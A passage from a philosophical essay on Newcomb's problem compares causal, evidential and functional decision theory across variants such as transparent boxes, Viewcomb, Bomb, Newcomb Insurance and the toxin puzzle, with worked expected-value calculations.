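This version has a flaw that the standard problem doesn't have. The predictor's forecast determines what the agent sees, and what she sees may determine what she does. Neal notes that for some agents no forecast could then be right, while for others any forecast would be:

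| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | Forecast that would be right | She leaves with |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | One-boxes | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxes | Two-boxes | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| One-boxes | Two-boxes | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Two-boxes | One-boxes | Neither | $1,001,000 or nothing |

One way to repair the case is to have the predictor forecast only what she would do on seeing the million, and fill the box if it expects her to leave the thousand. FDT then recommends leaving the thousand if the box is full and taking both boxes if it is empty. With R = 0.99, an agent with this policy averages

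0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010,

while an agent who would take both boxes in either case averages $11,000.

As with the blackmail letter, FDT gives weight to a situation the agent can see isn't actual. If her decision procedure had recommended taking both boxes, a predictor that had modelled it would probably have left the opaque box empty.

Followers of FDT generally find a full box here, while followers of CDT and EDT generally find an empty one. Schwarz doesn't think this shows that FDT gives better advice, because someone looking at a million and someone looking at an empty box don't face the same choice. He concedes that this verdict isn't neutral, since FDT is motivated by the idea that the two situations are relevantly the same.

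One-boxers don't have to agree with FDT that they should take one box even when they can see the contents. Many would take both in that case, and EDT supports that choice because the predictor's record matters to them only while they don't know what is in the box.

### Paying not to look

If EDT is right about both versions, the agent has a reason to keep her eyes shut. Suppose that she may look before choosing, and that the predictor foresaw this and forecast what she would finally do. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and the predictor probably expected that. If she doesn't look, she will take one. With R = 0.99, the two prospects are worth

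Looking, then two-boxing: $11,000

Not looking, then one-boxing: $990,000

A follower of EDT would therefore pay up to $979,000 not to look. Wells calls this case Viewcomb. At the 90% accuracy he uses, the EDT follower would still pay up to $799,000.

The figure depends on the predictor's having taken the offer into account. Let p be her credence that it did. If it didn't, assume that her looking or not looking tells her nothing about the contents. The most she should pay not to look is then

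p × $980,000 − $1,000.

That is $489,000 at p = 0.5 and $8,800 at p = 0.01. If she is sure the offer was an afterthought that the predictor missed, she has no reason to pay.

A follower of CDT would never pay. She looks, takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000. Wells points out that followers of EDT are richer on average even after paying, so their winnings can't be used as an argument against EDT here. Somebody who looked and then took one box regardless would be richer still, but he calls that insane, since she would sometimes take only a box that she could see was empty. FDT's policy avoids that mistake. An agent who follows FDT can look for free and still average $990,010 with the predictor that forecasts her response to a full box.

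### Is it irrational to avoid free information?

According to a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, it is always rational to gather more evidence before a decision if doing so takes almost no money or effort. The reasoning is that someone who has seen the evidence can still do whatever she would have done without it, and sometimes she will learn that another act is better.

Wells cites Viewcomb as a violation of this theorem. Good's reasoning assumes that the million is equally likely to be in the box whether or not the agent looks. A follower of CDT can accept this, because looking doesn't change what is in the box. For a follower of EDT, the chance of a full box is 0.99 if she doesn't look and 0.01 if she does. If she could treat it as 0.99 in both cases, looking would be worth $991,000 to her, which is $1,000 more than not looking. She avoids looking because deciding to look is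 evidence that the box is empty, not because she is bad at using evidence.

This consistency doesn't make her behaviour attractive. Suppose the agent pays $900,000 for a blindfold after the predictor has put the million in the box. She leaves with $100,000, although looking could not have removed the million. A two-boxer can fairly say that one-boxing looked more sensible when it meant giving up only $1,000.

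Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT but are fairly lenient about a version in which not looking costs $1. As they see it, the agent pays to stop her later self from making a choice that she now thinks worse. She would rather bind herself to one-boxing for free, but she doesn't have that option. On this view, the blindfold is a commitment device, though a strange one, because she needs protection only from a true belief.

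They compare this with a case in which the information wouldn't affect any later choice that matters. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. First they put him in a cell for two rounds. In each round a light flashes, red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and with probability 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light flash red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain he will decide the same way each time he sees red.

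John now sees a red light. If he never pays, a red light is reliable evidence of torture. If he always pays, he has rigged some of the red lights, so red is weaker evidence. Suppose he reasons like a thirder and gives weight to each red flash he might be seeing. His probability of torture is then 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does. Under EDT, he should therefore pay if he cares enough about avoiding torture, even though paying doesn't affect the coin. CDT and FDT both recommend keeping the dollar.

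This looks like a clearer mistake than buying the blindfold, because John gets nothing from it except a less informative light. But whether EDT recommends paying depends on how he handles his uncertainty about which round he is in. If he uses only the fact that he sees red at least once, as a halfer would, his probability of torture is about 0.839 whether he pays or not, so EDT no longer recommends paying. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that such a rule would invalidate their argument. A defender of EDT who uses it must also defend a disputed view about self-locating belief.

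### A note about a bomb

With transparent boxes, FDT oddly recommends that an agent leave behind $1,000 in plain view. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case where the known loss is much worse. An agent faces two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put a bomb in Left only if the simulated agent took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The predictor left a note saying that she expected the agent to take Right, so the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

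CDT and EDT both recommend taking Right and losing $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left, because if the agent's procedure had produced "Left", the simulation would have produced it too and there would be no bomb. But there is a bomb, so an agent who follows this advice will burn to death, and the prediction will have been wrong. He considers this recommendation more implausible than anything EDT or CDT recommends.

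*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends FDT using what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. The forecast and the choice both depend on the agent's procedure, just as a calculator's display and a prediction of that display both depend on the addition function. An agent whose procedure produces "Left" almost never finds a bomb.

The arithmetic gives this limited support. Let D be the loss, in dollars, that would be as bad for her as burning to death. A policy of taking Left loses (1 − R) × D on average, and one of taking Right loses $100. If the error rate, 1 − R, is one in a trillion trillion, Left is the better policy for any D below $10²⁶. If R = 0.99, Left is better only for D below $10,000, so FDT recommends Right to almost everyone. If D is $10,000,000, FDT recommends Left only when the predictor is wrong less than once in 100,000 cases.

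It also matters what the simulated agent saw. If the simulation had no bomb and no note, the note gives the real agent information that the simulated one lacked. Her procedure can then produce "Left" without a warning and "Right" when she reads that Left will kill her. FDT recommends that combination, because the simulated agent would still take Left and the real one would usually find no bomb. MacAskill's objection therefore works only if the simulation included the same warning, though he could stipulate that it did.

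If he does, FDT's defenders have to accept that she should take Left. They can say she is merely unlucky, as Demski did about refusing blackmail. That won't satisfy anyone who thinks rationality means making the best of one's actual situation, since she could still survive by paying $100 to take Right. But Bomb is an objection to FDT's reason for one-boxing, not to one-boxing itself, because EDT recommends one box in the standard problem and Right in Bomb.

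### Baseball bets with an announcement

An agent who follows EDT can also lose money by adjusting to information. Schwarz describes a case that Arntzenius published in 2008. An agent must bet on one of two baseball teams, the Yankees or the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of the time. A bet on them pays $1 if they win and loses $2 if they don't. A bet on the Red Sox pays $2 if they win and loses $1 if they don't. Before each bet, a perfect predictor announces whether the agent will win it.

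If the agent hears that she will win, the Red Sox bring $2 and the Yankees $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox cost her $1 and the Yankees $2. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox whatever she hears. The average returns per game are

Always betting on the Yankees: 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70

Always betting on the Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

A follower of EDT loses 70 cents per game on bets she could have avoided, and before hearing the announcement she would pay up to $1.40 to have the predictor keep quiet. Arntzenius concludes that the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument gives no reason to prefer EDT, because here the supposedly irrational CDT bettor gets richer.

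Ahmed's reply is that only what the agent can foresee from her own evidence counts. It applies here because after the announcement she can foresee that a bet on the Red Sox will pay better. People who bet on the Red Sox do worse overall because they hear "You will lose" in 90% of games, compared with 10% for people who bet on the Yankees.

The argument's claim about CDT is also open to question. Wells, who wants an argument of this kind against EDT to succeed, calls Arntzenius's version ingenious but says that other critics have found it subtly unsound. One difficulty is that CDT's recommendation depends on which bet the agent expects to make. Suppose that she intends to bet on the Yankees and hears that she will lose, from which she can infer that the Red Sox will win. Her bet doesn't affect the game, so CDT now gives her a reason to switch to the Red Sox. But if she expects to switch, the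 same announcement implies that the Yankees will win, and CDT gives her a reason to switch back.

So a bettor who always backs the Yankees isn't clearly following CDT. Some bettors would also make it impossible for the announcement to always be true. If the agent would back the Yankees on hearing "You will win" and the Red Sox on hearing "You will lose", then either announcement would be false in a game that the Red Sox win. The case works only if the predictor never meets anyone who responds like this. Neal found the same flaw in the transparent boxes.

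This makes the case weaker evidence for CDT than the averages suggest, though EDT still loses 70 cents per game. Arntzenius dismisses the wealth objection to CDT but regards decision instability as a real problem for the theory. Decision instability occurs when an agent's leaning towards an act gives her a reason against it.

### Newcomb Insurance

Two-boxers say that whatever the predictor did, a one-boxer could have done better by taking both boxes. Ahmed devised a case, Newcomb Insurance, to show that the same complaint applies to followers of CDT. The predictor puts $100 in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing and nothing if it expects two-boxing. The transparent box is empty. After the agent takes her box or boxes, but before anyone opens the opaque one, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong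 wins $75 or loses $25. She knows about the bet from the start.

Her total winnings are:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes, bets it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One-boxes, bets it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two-boxes, bets it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two-boxes, bets it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The case gets its name from the two middle rows, where the bet insures her against not knowing the forecast.

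When she bets, she has already taken the box or boxes. With R = 0.99, a bet that the forecast was right is worth $24 on average, and a bet that it was wrong is worth −$24. Under both EDT and CDT, she should bet that it was right.

When she chooses between the boxes, she can foresee that bet. Two-boxing will bring her $25 whether the box is full or empty. One-boxing will bring her $125 if it is full and cost her $75 if it is empty. CDT therefore recommends whichever choice she thinks the predictor probably expected. EDT recommends one-boxing, which is worth $123 on average.

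Either way, a follower of CDT ends up with a sequence of acts that pays less in both columns than another sequence she could have chosen. Whether she one-boxes or two-boxes, if she bets that the forecast was right, she could have had $50 more by making the other choice and betting that it was wrong. Ahmed admits that followers of EDT are open to the same complaint, and argues that "You could have done better" is therefore no reason to prefer CDT.

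In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz replies that the complaint makes sense for single choices but not for sequences. An agent should make the most of her situation, and she controls only what she does now. She should treat her later acts like another person's. Two players who defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would both have done better by cooperating, but neither could bring that about alone. Likewise, an agent who has one-boxed can't go back and take both boxes. She also wouldn't really have been better off if she had taken both, because she would still have bet that the forecast was right.

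Schwarz admits that the result is strange. Nothing relevant happens between the choice of boxes and the bet, and the agent's beliefs and desires stay the same. Yet if she made both choices together, CDT would rule out combinations it allows when she makes them one after the other. He explains the difference by saying that simultaneous choices would give her control over the combination. This answers Ahmed's charge well, although it makes the timing of the two choices matter more than many people would expect.

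Neal instead doubts that the case could occur. Suppose the agent tries to use CDT to settle her whole plan in advance. If she thinks the predictor expected one-boxing, her best plan is to two-box and bet that the prediction was wrong. But as she leans towards two-boxing, she comes to think the predictor expected that, so it becomes better to one-box and bet that the prediction was wrong. Once she leans towards one-boxing, two-boxing looks better again.

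Neal supposes that she has ten hours and a button that switches her provisional choice between one box and two. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, but she can't tell exactly when the choice will become final. He expects her to keep switching until time runs out, so that she ends up with one box about half the time. When she presses the button will depend on things like an uncomfortable chair or a stray thought about dinner. The predictor can't learn such details from statistics about other people, so he concludes that it would have to simulate her to be right even 80% of the time. Betting on its accuracy is worthwhile only if it is right more than 75% of the time.

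If the predictor does simulate her, Neal thinks the charge against CDT no longer holds. Suppose the real and simulated agents both intend to one-box and bet that the forecast was right, which pays $125. If only the real agent switches to two-boxing and betting that the forecast was wrong, she gets $175. If only the simulated agent switches, the box will be empty and the real agent will lose $75. Switching therefore pays $50 on average, so CDT recommends keeping to the original plan, as EDT does.

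Neal also objects to Ahmed's remark that the predictor neither knows nor cares about the bet. Knowing that a bet is coming will change how some people choose between the boxes. So a predictor that relies on past choices must use choices made by people who expected to bet, and one that runs simulations must tell the simulated agent about the bet.

Schwarz's argument that the case is impossible is less secure. It covers only agents who try to choose a whole plan, or who choose between the boxes without allowing for how they will later bet. An agent who reasons as Schwarz recommends can settle on one-boxing and betting that the forecast was right, without wavering. A predictor could learn from statistics that people like her usually do this. Neal doubts that her first guess about the forecast should determine her choice, but in practice it could. Schwarz's defence of CDT doesn't depend on the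 case being impossible.

Schwarz's defence limits how a two-boxer can appeal to the onlooker. Suppose that the friend behind the glass could recommend a whole plan for Newcomb Insurance. He would tell her to two-box if he saw $100 and to one-box if he saw an empty box, and in either case to bet that the predictor was wrong. She can therefore work out in advance that he would recommend betting against the predictor, yet when the time comes CDT tells her to bet that it was right. A two-boxer who accepts Schwarz's defence can reply that the friend's advice counts only when it concerns a single choice. Once she has taken one box, he would tell her to bet that the predictor was right if he saw the money and wrong if he didn't, so she could not know his advice without asking him.

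## Deliberation and commitment after the prediction

Even if nobody threatens the agent, moves her hand or offers her a bet, she can keep thinking after the prediction. If she was leaning towards one box when the predictor examined her, but the dominance argument later persuades her to take both, will she find the million?

What the opaque box contains depends on how much of the agent's thinking the predictor foresaw. Her inclination is the way she was leaning when the predictor examined her. Her disposition is what she would choose if nothing happened between the prediction and the choice, so it takes into account any further thinking she would do on her own. An agent who is left alone and talks herself into two-boxing was inclined to take one box but disposed to take both. A predictor that reads only inclinations will have put the million in the box, while one that can follow her reasoning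 to its end will have left it empty.

### Burgess's two stages

Simon Burgess proposed in 2004 that the right advice changes when the predictor finishes collecting information. Until then, the agent can influence the brain state that the predictor will read, so she should commit to one-boxing. Afterwards she can no longer influence the forecast, so she should take both boxes. CDT supports both pieces of advice.

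Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, calls Burgess's approach a futile attempt to outwit the predictor. Burgess has to separate the brain state that the predictor reads from the later one that produces the choice. But a reliable predictor wouldn't rely on the wrong brain state, and it would anticipate the switch. Slezak compares the agent to the servant in Somerset Maugham's story who flees from Death in Baghdad to Samarra, where Death had an appointment with him that night.

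The predictor doesn't have to anticipate a switch very often to make switching the worse policy. Suppose it anticipates the switch with probability w, and otherwise believes the agent's commitment and puts the million in. An agent who commits and then switches expects $1,001,000 − w × $1,000,000. One who keeps her commitment expects $990,000 at R = 0.99. Switching is the better policy only if w is below 0.011, and a predictor that is right about 99% of two-boxers will usually anticipate the switch much more often than that.

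This counts against switching as a plan, but Burgess can say that he isn't recommending a plan. He gives advice for two different situations, and an agent in the later one gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, whatever she did earlier. But an agent who accepts all of his advice before the examination knows that she will take both boxes, so it is hard to see how she could sincerely commit to taking one.

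### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes a similar difficulty without a predictor. A billionaire offers an agent $1,000,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention at midnight, and if she has it, the money will be in her account by 10 a.m. She needn't drink anything to get the money, and she is free to change her mind once she has it.

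She would gladly put up with a day's illness for a million dollars. But she can foresee that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink, because the money will already have arrived or not. If she plans to form the intention now and drop it after midnight, she doesn't really intend to drink. The contract also rules out forcing herself, such as by hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink or by having a hypnotist implant the intention.

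Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under our control. He sees intentions as dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act, so a reward for intending to act doesn't help someone form the intention if they have no reason to perform the act. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, finds the same structure in Newcomb's problem, where an agent can have a reason to intend to one-box without having a reason to do it.

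The parallel between Kavka's toxin puzzle and Newcomb's Problem is limited because the billionaire pays for an intention held at midnight, while Newcomb's predictor forecasts an act. Someone who sincerely intended at midnight to drink the toxin and later changed her mind would keep the million without falling ill. In Newcomb's Problem, an agent may sincerely intend to take one box and still find it empty, because the predictor foresaw that her intention wouldn't last.

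EDT also treats the two cases differently. By the afternoon the agent knows whether she has been paid, so drinking would give her no good news and EDT recommends against it. In Newcomb's problem she hasn't seen what is in the opaque box when she chooses. Kavka also rules out statistics that would favor drinking, since in his story either the agent is the first person to receive the offer or past winners drank less often than past losers.

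### When does the agent decide?

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that a rational agent drinks the toxin and takes one box, and that CDT recommends both. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but came to think that two-boxers sound self-pitying when they complain that irrationality is rewarded.

His argument separates the decision from the act. On the usual picture, which he attributes to Ellery Eells, some earlier state of the agent causes the forecast and also, separately, her decision:

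earlier state → forecast → contents of the opaque box

earlier state → decision → act

If that is right, deciding on one box does nothing to fill it. Spohn suggests that the decision itself could be the common cause:

decision → forecast → contents of the opaque box

decision → act

Here the decision has two effects, and the million is worth far more than the $1,000 she gives up. He compares this with a version of the smoking case in which smoking is harmless but the desire to smoke causes cancer. Someone who knew this would have a causal reason not to have the desire.

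The argument requires the agent to decide before the forecast and stick to her decision. Spohn therefore counts someone as decided only if she refuses to reconsider. If she expects to decide again about the same act, she hasn't yet decided. An agent therefore can't follow both parts of Burgess's advice as a single plan.

It is harder to see how an agent who first hears about the boxes after the prediction could have decided earlier. Spohn answers that by deliberating, she may discover that she was committed to one-boxing all along. He compares this commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people hold without ever having considered the question. He admits this may be the weak part of his account.

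Spohn's argument seems weak when it relies on latent commitments, even if people have them. An agent who discovers that she was already committed to one-boxing has learned something about herself, but her discovery didn't cause the million to be there. If she takes one box in the hope of finding out that she was committed, she is reasoning as EDT recommends. The argument works best for someone who thought about the problem and made up her mind before the examination.

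Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to repair this by treating the decision as a process that begins before the prediction and ends with the act. They compare it to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, yet a golfer who plans to stop at impact will hit bad shots, because the parts of a swing aren't independent. Similarly, they argue, a rational agent's later choice has to cohere with the beliefs, desires and habits of reasoning that the predictor examined.

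Viger and colleagues accept that the agent may change her mind several times after the examination, but they think there will have been earlier signs of her final choice that the predictor could detect. An agent might convince herself that she will one-box, infer that the predictor was also convinced, and then take both boxes. They say the predictor would foresee this too, and would still be right 99% of the time if everyone tried it. They make an exception for an agent who falls ill just before the game and sends a friend in her place. The predictor never examined the friend, so the friend should take both boxes.

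The golf analogy supports planning to follow through, but it doesn't show that the follow-through itself affects the ball. If someone caught the club just after impact, the ball would fly on as before. A two-boxer says that, similarly, a change of mind the predictor didn't foresee leaves the million where it is.

Viger and colleagues also imagine a case in which the million starts in the box, but if the predictor expects two-boxing, it sets a trapdoor that drops the money out when the agent lifts the lid on the $1,000. They think few two-boxers would lift that lid, and that Newcomb's problem is closer to this case than two-boxers admit. Under CDT, however, the two cases are easy to tell apart, because leaving the $1,000 saves the million when the trapdoor is set but gains nothing in Newcomb's problem if the box is empty.

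Neal rejects both accounts because people can reconsider. He also criticizes one paper's version of the problem, which allows only one minute for the choice. He remarks that if the argument really needed such a short limit, the paper would refute itself, since it clearly took longer than a minute to write.

Much of this disagreement is about which state counts as the decision. Neal is right that inclinations change, and Viger and colleagues are right that a sufficiently good predictor can foresee many of those changes. Neither point settles what the agent should do, because an agent's disposition can be foreseeable even if the agent can't influence the forecast once the predictor has made it.

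### The tickle defence

Deliberation can also lead followers of EDT to two-box, if they learn enough about themselves. The tickle defence began as the reply about cravings in the smoking case. The "tickle" is the craving, or any other sign of the common cause that an agent can notice before she acts.

Eells refined the defence so that the agent needn't feel anything in particular. He argued that the common cause, whatever it is, can affect a rational agent's act only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what these are, they screen off her act from the common cause, and so from the forecast.

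Suppose half of all agents are inclined to one-box and half to two-box. A scan reads this inclination with 99% accuracy, and the predictor goes by the scan. In each group, 5% of agents later change their minds, for reasons the scan doesn't detect. The forecast matches the final act if the scan was right and the agent didn't change her mind, or if the scan was wrong and she did:

0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941.

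The predictor is therefore 94.1% accurate overall. The values under EDT depend on what the agent knows about herself:

| What she knows | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her inclination | $941,000 | $60,000 |
| She was inclined to one-box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| She was inclined to two-box | $10,000 | $11,000 |

An agent who doesn't know her inclination takes one box. If she does know it, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so she takes both boxes, whichever way she was inclined.

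This result can't hold for everyone. If all agents knew their inclinations and followed EDT, everyone inclined to one-box would change her mind, and the predictor would be right only half the time instead of 94.1% of the time. The informed agent must therefore be fairly unusual. Neal raises a related objection to Eells, arguing that his assumption that all participants are rational conflicts with the requirement that nothing the agent knows should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy.

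### When self-knowledge isn't enough

For EDT to recommend taking both boxes, the agent must also be more than about 99.995% sure that she was inclined to one-box. Suppose she is 99% sure. Taking one box would raise her confidence to about 99.95%, while taking both would lower it to about 83.9%, because agents who take both were usually inclined to do so. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth about $989,500 and two-boxing about $833,200.

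David Lewis raised a general form of this objection in 1981. He granted that a Newcomb problem might never arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes perfect self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who know themselves less well.

Screening off also fails if the predictor can foresee changes of mind. Suppose the agent is certain that she was inclined to one-box, and the scan detects a fraction v of the agents like her who will switch and never misclassifies one who won't. The probability of a full box is then 0.99 if she one-boxes and 0.99(1 − v) if she two-boxes. EDT recommends one-boxing if 0.99v is above 0.001, so the scan has to detect only about one change of mind in 990.

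In 1984 Eells suggested that deliberation could provide the missing self-knowledge. An agent works out that EDT recommends one-boxing, notices that she now wants to one-box, and treats this as evidence of her earlier state. Once that evidence is strong enough, EDT favors taking both boxes by $1,000. But if the predictor followed her reasoning beyond her first conclusion, her change of mind also suggests that the opaque box is empty.

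The tickle defence can therefore lead EDT to recommend two-boxing only if the predictor relies on something the agent knows almost perfectly about herself and anticipates almost none of her later thinking. A laboratory brain scan might meet both conditions, but a predictor that stays 99% accurate about people who reconsider does not.

### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, proposed a different change in 1983. He suggested that an agent should choose for the person she expects to be once she has made her final decision. An act is ratifiable if EDT ranks it at least as high as every alternative, assuming she has finally decided to perform it. The test makes sense because an agent can decide on one act and perform another. For example, she might decide to take one box and then take both by mistake.

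Suppose the predictor forecasts an agent's final decision with 99% accuracy but can't foresee slips in carrying it out. If she has decided on one box, taking one is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she has decided on both, taking one is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable. Two-boxing is therefore the right choice under Jeffrey's rule, which doesn't refer to causes.

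If the predictor also foresees slips, the rule recommends taking one box. Whatever the agent has decided, the evidential expected value of taking one box is now $990,000 and that of taking both is $11,000, so only one-boxing is ratifiable. Jeffrey credited a counterexample of this kind to Bas van Fraassen. It suggests that the rule favored two-boxing only because of the assumption that the predictor could not foresee slips. CDT recommends taking both boxes in either case.

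Requiring a choice to be ratifiable can also leave an agent with no acceptable option. In Bostrom's Meta-Newcomb problem, neither choice is ratifiable, because deciding on either one gives her a reason to prefer the other. Jeffrey changed his mind about Newcomb's problem several times, and Slezak reports that by 2004 Jeffrey no longer considered it a genuine decision problem.

### Deliberation as repeated updating

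Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a step-by-step process. An agent starts with a probability for each act and uses these probabilities to estimate what the predictor expected. She then calculates the value of each act, raises the probabilities of those that look better than her current mixture of acts, and repeats the calculation. Deliberation ends when the probabilities stop changing.

One of his rules for the change is

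new Pr(A) = (c × Pr(A) + gain of A) / (c + sum of all gains),

where the gain of an act is the amount by which its value exceeds what she currently expects to win, or zero if it doesn't. The constant c determines how cautiously she moves.

Take a follower of CDT with R = 0.99 and c = $1,000 who starts out 50% likely to one-box. Her probability that the box is full is 0.5, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. On average she expects $500,500. Two-boxing has a gain of $500 and one-boxing has none, so her new probability of one-boxing is

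(1,000 × 0.5 + 0) / (1,000 + 500) = 1/3.

She now thinks it less likely that the predictor expected one-boxing. Her probability of a full box falls to

0.99 × 1/3 + 0.01 × 2/3 ≈ 0.337,

and the two acts are worth about $336,700 and $337,700. Further steps take her probability of one-boxing to 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and so on towards zero. There, one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

The agent's expected winnings fall at every step of her deliberation, and a one-boxer will find it strange to call this progress. The two-boxer can answer that her thinking hasn't removed any money from the boxes, and that she is only learning more about what sort of reasoner the predictor examined.

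In this problem, the agent always ends up taking both boxes, even if she starts out certain that she will take only one. In Newcomb Insurance, her starting point matters because CDT recommends whichever choice she thinks the predictor expected. Each step of deliberation moves her closer to one-boxing if she starts out more than 50% confident that she will one-box, and closer to two-boxing if she starts out less than 50% confident.

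### Can she predict her own choice?

Skyrms's model assumes that a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to her own acts. Isaac Levi denied this, holding that "deliberation crowds out prediction". If she is certain that she will choose rationally and can already tell which act is rational, she should give the other act a probability of zero. She then no longer regards it as something she might do, so she has nothing left to decide.

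Spohn had defended a similar principle, "no probabilities for acts", since the 1970s. One argument for it is that an agent's willingness to bet on her own act doesn't reveal how likely she thought the act was before she was offered the bet. A bet that costs $1,000 and pays $3,000 if she takes one box gives a follower of CDT a reason to take one box, since $3,000 is more than the $1,000 in the visible box. She would accept the bet even if she had been certain, before hearing of it, that she would take both boxes.

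James Joyce replied that beliefs about one's own choices are unusual but legitimate. A deliberating agent can be confident that she will take both boxes because she is deciding to, and she is still free to change that belief by changing her decision. Alan Hájek also argued that deliberation is compatible with prediction. The difficulty with bets shows at most that they are a poor way to measure such probabilities, since a person can have a belief even if a particular test for it would change it.

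Joyce and Hájek seem to have the stronger argument. An agent who has taken both boxes in every imagined version of the problem has good evidence about what she will do next, and it would be odd if she had to forget it when she started to deliberate. Levi's argument works better against being certain of one's own choice than against assigning it a probability between 0 and 1.

The dispute doesn't affect CDT's verdict in the standard problem. If the agent has no probability for one-boxing, she may have no definite probability for a full box, but two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever that probability is. EDT uses only the probability of a full box given each act, so it doesn't require a probability for the act itself. The dispute matters more when CDT's recommendation depends on the probability of each prediction, as it does in Newcomb Insurance.

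Spohn later compromised by including probabilities for acts in his model of an agent who reflects on her own decisions. To find the best act, he removes the decision she is now making from the model, along with the probabilities of the acts it controls. She can therefore predict her choice, but the prediction isn't one of her reasons for making that choice.

*Two-boxing is irrational* also divides the problem at the point where the agent forms a view about her choice. Before then, according to the paper, she rationally believes that she will almost certainly get more by one-boxing than by two-boxing. Once she has settled on two-boxing, she has reason to believe that the opaque box is empty, and she seems to gain nothing by leaving the $1,000. A two-boxer can accept both beliefs, since neither is about what her choice would cause.

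### Binding commitments before and after the prediction

A commitment is binding if the agent can't later undo it. Making a binding commitment to one-box before the examination is much less controversial than one-boxing itself. Schwarz says that everyone agrees an agent should commit to one-boxing if she can do so before the prediction. When he taught the problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers followed EDT. The one-boxers argued instead that committing to one-boxing would make the million likely to be there, and many of them accepted that this argument also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes. The argument is sound before the prediction, but it doesn't apply to an agent who made no commitment and is already facing the boxes.

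Suppose a device will make the agent take one box, and the predictor will know whether she has used it. If R = 0.99, an agent who follows CDT would pay up to $979,000 for the device before the examination, as she would for a foreseen threat. An agent who follows EDT and is sure she will take one box anyway has no reason to pay for it.

A follower of EDT may be less sure of this if she expects to learn her inclination. Return to the scan that reads inclinations with 99% accuracy, and suppose she doesn't yet know which way she will be inclined. If she will know it by the time she chooses, she will take both boxes either way, for an average of

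0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000.

If the device also fixes her inclination, using it before the scan is worth $990,000, so she would pay up to $489,000. Like the follower of CDT, she wants to bind herself because she foresees that her later self will take both boxes.

*Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* considers an agent who puts money in escrow to guarantee that she will one-box when she can see into both boxes. She can see the need for this commitment only if she thinks about her later choice. Real commitments carry small costs, such as fees and lost interest, and a myopic follower of EDT, who ignores her later choice, would stop endorsing the commitment once it cost anything.

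When the device becomes available only after the predictor has filled the boxes, CDT recommends refusing it even if it is free, because it can no longer affect the forecast and would cost the agent the visible $1,000. She should accept it only if she is paid at least $1,000. A follower of EDT reaches the same conclusion if she already knows her inclination and knows that the predictor read nothing else.

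Other followers of EDT may still want it. Suppose an agent intends to one-box but thinks there is a 5% chance that she will give in to the dominance argument. She believes that the predictor took the offer of the device into account and forecast what she would finally do, with 99% accuracy. Without the device she expects

0.95 × $990,000 + 0.05 × $11,000 = $941,050.

With the device, she expects $990,000, so EDT recommends paying up to $48,950 for it, even though it can't put any money in the box. A two-boxer will say that she is paying to avoid bad news, as she did when she bought a blindfold. If she is sure that the predictor didn't foresee the offer and she knows her own disposition, EDT gives her no reason to buy the device, because using it would give her no new evidence about what is in the box.
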